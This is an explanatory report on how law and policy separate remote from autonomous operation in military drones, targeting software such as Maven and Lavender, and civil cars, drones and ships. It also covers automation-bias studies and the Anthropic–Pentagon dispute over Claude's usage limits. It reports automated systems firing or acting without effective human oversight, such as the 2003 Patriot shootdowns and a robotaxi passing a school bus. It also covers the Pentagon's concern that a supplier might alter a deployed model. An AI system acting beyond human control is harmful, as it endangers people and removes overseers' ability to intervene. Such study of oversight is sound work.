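Anduril's Altius is harder to classify because it can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, although the company's chief executive has described an operator who approves each attack. Making the drone autonomous would not require changes to its airframe, sensors or warhead. If the software cannot attack until an operator presses a button, Anduril would have to alter the software. If the software can attack unaided and only a written procedure requires approval, a new order would be enough.

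Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Because these limits are set by order, the ministry could relax them without modifying the drones.

### What wreckage and video can prove

Wreckage is most informative about how a drone was controlled when a component is missing. The V2U has no radio, which rules out remote control. Kronshtadt, the maker of the Orion, a large Russian drone, promised steadily increasing autonomy, but Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Orions found no sign of the advanced onboard computing that AI usually needs. CSIS concluded that people still piloted them conventionally, with limited automated help. A drone that carries both a radio and a capable computer could be either remotely piloted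 or autonomous.

Video is limited in a different way, because even an expert reading of a flight path shows only who was steering and not who chose the target, which is the criterion in the US test. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" can take over in the last phase of an attack. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone told CSIS that the Lancet's movements looked more like those of a human pilot. These accounts could both be true, because the operator can choose whether to switch the feature on.

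The decisive evidence of whether a drone was operating autonomously is usually in its software, which armies have good reason to hide. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs to protect Ukraine's lead, because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. The encryption would also keep an independent inspector from reading the rules a drone uses to select targets. Even with access, an inspector might find several modes without learning which one the crew had used, and an attack drone normally destroys itself along with any record it carried.

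A log kept at the control station could settle many of these disputes. If it recorded that an operator marked a lorry at 10:02 and the link failed at 10:03, the drone was pursuing a target chosen by a person. If the link failed first and the drone marked the lorry itself, it was acting autonomously. But the army that launched the drone holds the log, and publishing it could reveal how the weapon resists jamming or expose an unlawful attack.

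Loose language also makes it harder to tell remote operation from autonomy. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any drone with nobody on board. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but CSIS notes that people were still operating the machines remotely.

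### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous attack drone?

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons, as the US defines them, for decades, including radar-hunting munitions like the Harpy. Experts disagree about newer drones that use cameras to recognise vehicles or people.

The most direct claim appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, described a test about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Ukrainian operators then flew other drones into the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

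If the account is accurate, those drones were autonomous under any reasonable reading of the US test, because nobody had chosen the soldiers or the truck. However, UNITED24 Media called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence of such a killing, and in August *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, still treated the drone test as unconfirmed. Without video from the attack, it would also be hard to rule out that another weapon had caused some of the damage.

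Some analysts doubted that the technology was ready. Around the end of 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because AI had not developed far enough. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, likewise held that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

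By 2026 CSIS had moved towards the opposite view, but not consistently. *Defining Autonomy*, its paper from that year, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The paper later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The two statements can both be true if they use different thresholds. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal and then plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike it. The US test, in Directive 3000.09, requires much less. A V2U that followed a route programmed by its crew and then picked one lorry out of several to attack would be an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even though it would lack end-to-end autonomy.

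## Targeting software and the value of human approval

Software can do much of the target selection before anyone launches a weapon. A program proposes the target, a person approves it, and an ordinary aircraft or gun fires. Definitions that centre on the weapon fit this arrangement poorly, because the weapon may have little autonomy and the person may spend only a few seconds on the approval.

### What Maven and Delta do

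The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like military equipment. An officer can accept or reject each mark, nominate the object as a target and pass it to a unit with a suitable weapon. In March 2026 deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal long-term programme. CSIS considers it better at showing where the enemy is than at running a battle, because it was not designed to plan missions, keep friendly aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones at once.

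Ukraine's Delta comes closer to doing those things. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Soldiers use it to tell friend from foe, keep drones out of each other's way and watch live video that AI has analysed.

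People still decide whether to attack. According to CSIS, a typical mission with one FPV drone involves three to six people, including a commander who makes that decision. But Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, which creates a strong incentive to let software do more of this work. CSIS expects such systems eventually to make decisions at every stage, from detecting a target to choosing and using a weapon.

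### Why a brief approval is enough

Suppose a program marks a lorry as a missile launcher. An officer looks at the picture for five seconds and presses "accept", and a pilot drops a guided bomb on the lorry. Under Directive 3000.09 the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because it strikes only a target that an operator has selected. The program probably falls outside the directive, because it is not itself a weapon system.

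The definition depends on whether an operator selected the target, not how carefully. It sets no minimum time for the decision and doesn't require the officer to look at the original image or find a second source. The bomb would be in the same category even if the officer had studied the lorry for an hour.

The separate requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could in principle rule out a five-second approval. But it applies to weapon systems, not targeting software, and a bomb easily meets it if the crew decides when and where to drop it. The law of war gives more protection, since attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. After a strike, however, it is hard to prove that five seconds was too little time to verify the target.

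The Senate's draft defence bill would partly close this gap. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the standard for weapons to planning software. But the draft does not specify what that judgment must involve, so officials could still accept a very brief review.

### How long people spend on each target

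Few public figures exist on human approval of targets. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 Bloomberg article, Katrina Manson reported that one US targeting officer estimated he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The article also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, so the officer's check was worth having. However, the speed estimate comes from one person, and confirming that an object is a tank is only one step towards ordering a strike.

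Lavender, an Israeli system, scored people in Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

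NOTUS reported that Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets months earlier. Preparing targets early creates a risk that the information will be out of date by the time of the attack. US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were outdated. Spending longer reviewing the target would not have prevented the mistake unless somebody had checked the label against newer information.

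The time an officer needs therefore depends on what is being checked. A few seconds may be enough to identify a tank in open desert. But studying a picture of a man in a house, for any length of time, won't establish whether he is a fighter, so the officer has to rely on the evidence behind the program's suggestion.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The crews had different roles in the two incidents.

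On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had mistaken the aircraft for a radar-homing missile heading straight for the crew, and they approved the attack after the Tornado did not reply to an electronic query. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. It also found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

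On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody ordered the crew to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew were supervising and could have stopped it, but did not realise in time that they needed to.

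Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force called for operators to have more involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests that this helps only if they also have the time, information and training to disagree with the computer.

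### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias". In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer that warned them of events they needed to respond to, and half had only the instruments. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Many of the students with the computer also followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

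Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more likely to accept bad advice from AI.

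Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide whether to attack one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their decision at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

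None of these studies tested trained targeting officers using real systems, and advice can improve decisions as well as worsen them. Professionals may be better at resisting bad advice, though the Patriot crews were professionals too. The studies do show that having the power to reject a suggestion is poor evidence that people will reject a wrong one. An army could measure this by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many its officers catch. If the officers accepted nearly all the errors, their approval would add very little.

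### Extending the definition to command software

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposed in 2026 that the Pentagon treat "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system. The agent could be inside a munition or be software that commands munitions and directs forces. CSIS argues that because the directive already defines weapons by function, it makes little sense for the definition to cover only the munition. It adds that NSPM-11 requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, as well as the weapons they direct.

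CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now and to build command software that can manage drones from any manufacturer, so its proposal is not meant to slow the technology down.

Suppose command software detects a convoy, chooses a lorry and orders a drone to destroy it, without anyone approving any step. The drone receives a specific target and may look like an ordinary guided munition. Under the CSIS definition, the software would be the autonomous weapon system and would presumably need senior review.

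Maven with an officer pressing "accept" would still fall outside that definition, because a human must intervene again before anything fires. CSIS also offers a much wider formula, under which the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, but also a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers or one that translates intercepted messages.

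There are good arguments against a scope this wide. Senior review takes the time of some of the Pentagon's busiest officials. Engineers may change command software every week, and someone might have to decide after each change whether the new version differs substantially from the approved one. If the review covered hundreds of programs, it would probably become a formality, and officials would have less time to review the munitions that choose their own targets.

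An agent's boundaries are also unclear, like those of the components "operating together" in the UN text. If programs from several companies share the work of selecting and engaging a target, no single program does both, so reviewers would have to examine the programs together.

The directive may also already cover the clearest case, software that can launch a missile without human approval. The Pentagon's usual definition of a weapon system includes a weapon and the equipment it needs to operate, so a lawyer could argue that the missile and the software form one autonomous weapon system, despite the exclusion for systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters wrote the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. Just Security, which was not responding to CSIS, also preferred updating the directive to overhauling it.

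The narrower CSIS definition is a useful clarification because developers should not escape review by moving the decision from the drone to a server. The wider formula deals poorly with hasty approval. Separate rules for advisory software would do more. They could require tests of how often officers catch the software's errors and records of what officers saw before approving a strike.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

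US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded its developer, Anthropic, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over those two limits.

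In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes "fully autonomous weapons" as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging ...". *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* reproduces the passage. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also called "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy.

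The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, seemed to agree on the main point. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the two descriptions do not match each other or the directive:

| Case | US directive | Anthropic's "fully autonomous" | Pentagon's "without human involvement" |
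|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes a target and an officer approves it | Human-selected | No | No |
| Drone homes in on a vehicle its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Ship's gun picks incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Unclear, since the crew is still "on the loop" | No, since the crew supervises |
| Munition hunts any enemy radar by itself | Autonomous | Yes | Unclear, since a person launches it |

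Anthropic's limit did not cover the use of AI in targeting that has caused the most concern, because an officer who approved 80 of Claude's suggestions an hour would still be a human in the loop. The Pentagon's statement excluded even less if deciding to deploy the weapon counts as human involvement, as it does in the loose sense of "in the loop".

### How the dispute reached the courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

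The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operations beyond its usage policy. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

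Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The court also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

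The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for regarding the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion stands unless the full court decides otherwise. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

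### Borrowing an unsettled definition

Directive 3000.09 has no category called "lethal autonomous warfare" or "fully autonomous weapons." A company that wants to keep its software out of autonomous weapons has to specify whether "autonomous" describes what a weapon can do or how soldiers use it, whether a weapon that people supervise counts, and whether the limit applies to software that only proposes targets. Otherwise, each side can believe that the other has broken their agreement.

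Adopting the Pentagon's definition would not have fully solved the problem, because the Pentagon can change it. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive little more than three months after Anthropic's refusal. A contract could specify the 2023 version, but that version leaves unclear how the definition applies to scattered formations and command software.

Somebody also has to decide doubtful cases. If a commander has to call a supplier during a battle to ask whether a drone is "fully autonomous", the supplier has some power over the operation, even if it doesn't want it. This problem is the strongest part of the Pentagon's objection. The parties could reduce it by agreeing on worked examples beforehand and leaving disputes to a later audit.

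Without an audit, Anthropic had no way to enforce its limits, which were purely contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

"All lawful uses" is clearer about who decides, but it sets no separate limit on autonomy, so it would permit any autonomous weapon that complied with the law of war and other legislation. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so suppliers are less able to insist on their own limits.

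A more precise definition might not have saved the agreement, because Hegseth objected to a private company setting the limit at all. He told Anthropic's representatives that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In the commentary with Horowitz, Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, argues that Congress should set the limits of military AI. A statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, though Congress would still have to decide whether a few seconds of human approval are enough.

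## How civil law separates remote from autonomous vehicles, drones and ships

Transport regulators have had to draw the same line for cars, drones and ships. They mostly ask who is driving, flying or navigating, because that person has legal duties that someone else must take over if a machine does the job. Road, air and sea law use different tests.

### Driving levels and remote help

The best-known scale for cars comes from SAE, a US-based engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, has six levels, which depend on how the system and the person share the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching the road and reacting to it.

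At level 0 the person does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both, but the person keeps watching and is still the driver. At level 3 the system drives and the person must take over when alerted, perhaps with only a few seconds' notice. At level 4 the system needs nobody to take over, within limits such as one city or dry weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

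A car that somebody steers from an office over a video link can be at level 0 with nobody inside it, because the levels do not depend on where the driver is. BSI (2023) reprints the British standards body's 2022 definition of remote driving alongside a newer one. The 2022 definition follows SAE's and includes the note "Remote driving is not driving automation."

The 2021 edition of J3016 also distinguished remote driving from remote assistance, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains. In remote driving, a distant person takes over tasks such as steering and braking. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice to a driverless car that has met something it cannot handle. In SAE's example, a car stops at unexpected roadworks and receives a new path around them. The remote worker chooses the path, but the car still steers itself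 and watches for pedestrians.

J3016 is a voluntary standard and does not determine who is liable for a crash. It also advises against using the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to very different levels of automation.

### The British test

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A vehicle that someone is driving or monitoring in this way is therefore not travelling autonomously, whether that person is in the front seat or in another city.

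Under British law, a self-driving car is not travelling autonomously if an employee is following it on live video and is prepared to intervene at once, for example by braking. It is travelling autonomously if the employee turns to other work and waits for an alert from the car. US weapons policy, by contrast, counts a machine as autonomous even when a person is supervising it. The American boundary therefore falls between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop", while the British boundary falls between "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

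To be authorised under the Act, a car must have a feature that its designers intend to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", which leaves ministers considerable discretion. A company therefore cannot make a car self-driving just by removing its remote staff. The Act requires both intention and ability, which overlap awkwardly in Directive 3000.09.

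Authorisation moves responsibility for how the car drives from the person in it to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator. The "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in a position to take control of the car but is not controlling it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, with some exceptions. A licensed operator must oversee any car designed to travel without a user-in-charge.

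A remote worker cannot be a user-in-charge, because the Act requires a user-in-charge to be in the vehicle. Somebody who takes over the steering from a distance would not get the user-in-charge's protection and would probably be the driver under ordinary road law.

The test did not take effect when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* passed in May of that year, and the Act's official revised text later marked it as "prospective". As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

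### Germany's remote drivers

Germany has separate rules for cars that people drive remotely. The transport ministry's regulation, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), took effect in December 2025. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes a time-limited trial and suggests that a control centre could use remote driving to move shared cars between customers.

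The regulation treats remote driving as driving, so the person at the controls is the legal driver for as long as they steer the car "or must" steer it. A remote driver who leaves the desk in the middle of a journey is still the legal driver because they still have a duty to steer. This prevents drivers from escaping responsibility by neglecting the job.

Both the driver and the control station must be in Germany. The driver must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a suitable licence for three years without a break. Training covers transmission delays and the nausea some people get from driving by screen. If the keeper changes any part of the remote-driving system after approval, the car must stay off public roads until the federal motor authority consents. This is stricter than the Pentagon's "substantially differ" test for modified weapons.

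German officials express delay as the distance the car travels without its driver's control while data are in transit. At 50 kilometres an hour, a 300-millisecond delay amounts to about four metres.

The regulation also defines a "minimal-risk" state, in which the car stands still in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. Either the driver or the car can initiate this state, but when the link fails, only the car can. A car that a person steers for the whole journey therefore still needs some ability to drive itself.

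A German law from 2021 governs autonomous cars, and the new regulation leaves it unchanged. The law gives each car a "technical supervisor", who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes but does not drive it. If the car loses contact with the supervisor, it must enter a minimal-risk state. German law therefore treats steering and advising as separate roles and attaches duties to both.

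### Robotaxi staff: steering or advising?

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, and in 2026 politicians and companies argued about what the staff of driverless taxi services do. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February. The next day Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, told a Senate committee that some of its remote assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a letter to the transport secretary, a Republican congressman called these workers both "remote assistance operators" and "remote vehicle operators", though the second name suggests that they drive (Carter, 2026).

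Waymo rejected that suggestion, saying in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that its staff "are not passively monitoring" cars to see when they should step in. The company says its cars contact staff in ambiguous situations and can reject their advice. If that is accurate, the cars would probably be travelling autonomously under the British definition even while they wait for advice.

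*Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on 31 March 2026, accepts that remote staff generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). While they do so, the car is remotely driven under the SAE, British and German rules. It can return to driving itself a minute later, so a single label for the whole trip would be wrong.

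All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Under SAE's definitions it would not, because the car performs the driving task however often staff advise it. But a fleet that needs advice at every second junction depends on its staff far more than one that needs it once a month. J3016 could put both at level 4, so a regulator needs to know how often staff help as well as the level.

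The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report responds by citing a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, who was advising it but not steering. The ability to reject advice is least useful in such cases, because a car that requests help when it cannot interpret the scene may have little basis for recognising a wrong answer.

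Companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff, who make up half of its remote workforce. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance, and a single limit might not suit it, because a stationary car waiting for a route around roadworks can tolerate a longer delay than a car approaching a school bus.

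Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. His office also announced legislation on where remote staff work, how long signals take and what qualifications staff need. Such rules seem better than calling every remote adviser a driver. Advisers need rules because they can cause an accident without driving, but treating them as drivers would make them answerable for steering and braking that they do not control.

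### Drones: can the pilot intervene?

The EU's drone regulation, in the text published in May 2025 (EUR-Lex, 2025), defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that takes off, follows a stored route and lands by itself is not autonomous under this definition if its pilot can change its course at any point in the flight.

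EU law requires the pilot of a drone on automatic flight to monitor its course and remain able to intervene. This duty is separate from the definition of autonomous flight, so a pilot who stops monitoring the drone breaks the rule but does not make the flight autonomous, and remains responsible for it.

Nobody can perform the pilot's role in the usual way during an autonomous operation. The operator (the person or company that runs the flights) must ensure that the pilot's tasks are properly allocated. The EU does not permit autonomous flights in its low-risk "open" category, so the operator has to qualify under stricter rules.

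Read literally, the definition would make any drone autonomous as soon as jamming cut its link. The Pentagon's term "remotely operated platform" has the same weakness. Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, addresses this by excluding periods when the pilot cannot intervene because of a lost link or an emergency procedure. The test therefore applies to the operation as planned. EU product rules require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people.

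### Ships: one master, many functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began with numbered degrees. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes four:

- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes.
- Degree two: people control the ship from elsewhere, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from elsewhere, with no seafarers on board.
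- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

This scale mixes two criteria. The second and third degrees differ by whether there is a crew aboard, while the fourth depends on who makes the decisions and does not mention a crew. The IMO devised the degrees for a review of its treaties that it completed between 2021 and 2022. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide from a ship insurer, warns that they were not meant for classifying ships in service and are not mandatory.

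In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, and the code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary for now, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code, reproduced in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), classifies each function separately. A process is "autonomous" if its designers built and verified it to determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. A function is remotely operated if someone operates it from outside the ship. A cargo ship's engine room could run autonomously while a person on shore steers the ship, and this arrangement could change as the ship enters port. The owner must document which functions are autonomous or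 remote, who or what performs and supervises each one, and where. The Defense Science Board recommended much the same for military systems in 2012.

The term "maritime autonomous surface ship" is less precise. It means a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", yet the code also covers ships that people operate from shore. A newspaper report of an "autonomous ship" may therefore describe one that a person is steering from shore.

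At sea, one human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, whichever of its functions are autonomous, and must have the means to intervene. The master must be on board if anyone else is, but may otherwise be on shore. Under the code, the staff who manage the ship should also "always" be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions. This keeps responsibility clear, but it may be demanding if one centre manages several ships. The code partly allows for this with a suggestion that officials may need to review an approval when a centre adds a second ship.

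A ship that loses its connection should, where necessary, enter a "fallback state" that its owner has defined and can test. The code sensibly does not prescribe a particular state, since stopping may be safe in open water but could cause a collision in a busy strait. If the risks require it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback.

The code also calls for owners to keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Investigators of a collision could then establish whether a person or the software altered course. Outsiders usually cannot make that distinction after a drone strike.

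### The same situation under three tests

The road, drone and shipping definitions disagree most about a machine that drives itself while a person could take over:

| Situation | British road test | EU drone test | IMO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant person steers | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Remote operation |
| The machine steers and a distant person watches, ready to act | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous function under supervision |
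| The machine steers and a person could act but is not watching | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous function, but the master still answers for it |
| The machine steers and nobody can act | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous function, but contrary to the code's rules on oversight |

In the third row, the road and drone tests conflict directly. They conflict even within British law, because Britain kept the EU's definition for drones after leaving the Union. If a delivery company had one inattentive employee running a van and a drone from the same desk, British law would class only the van as autonomous.

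The tests differ largely because they have different purposes. The British road test helps decide when a person may stop watching without committing an offence, so it has to depend on whether anybody is watching. The EU drone test identifies flights in which a pilot cannot do a pilot's job, so a flight doesn't count as autonomous if the pilot is able to intervene. If the drone test applied to cars, a passenger would remain responsible for the driving as long as the car had a working brake pedal. Under the road test, a drone pilot could turn an ordinary flight into an autonomous one by looking away.

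The duties that apply when a machine loses its link are more alike. The Pentagon's 2012 rule, since deleted, specified only what a weapon must not do after losing contact. Civil regulators usually specify a condition the machine should reach, such as a standstill, a controlled landing or a fallback state. They need not first decide whether the machine is remotely operated or autonomous, because either kind may need to protect people when its staff cannot reach it.

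The EU's criterion is easier to verify than the British one, because an engineer can send the drone a command and see whether it obeys. However, a company could satisfy it with an override button that nobody has time to use. The British criterion is harder to evade in that way. But if one employee has 40 cars on a screen, an inspector would need shift rosters, screen records and response times to decide whether that person is monitoring any of them "with a view to immediate intervention".

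## How civilian law now treats AI agents and automated decisions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a payment system. The rules that apply to an agent depend mostly on what people use it for, whether it makes important decisions about individuals, and whom it acts for. They seldom depend on how autonomous it is.

### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

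The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, covers a machine-based system only if it is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's preamble explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The autonomy condition is a very low threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, exclude only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A program has some independence even if a person must supply every input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. A chatbot that drafts one email on request therefore meets the condition, as does an agent that runs a company's mailbox for a month.

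The Act's inference requirement excludes more software than its autonomy requirement. A payroll program that may run for years without human intervention is outside the Act if it only follows rules that people wrote, while a chatbot is covered even though it does nothing until somebody types. The Act's definition is therefore closer to a sophistication test than to the Pentagon's task test, although it doesn't require a system to keep learning after its release.

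The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took the same position in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

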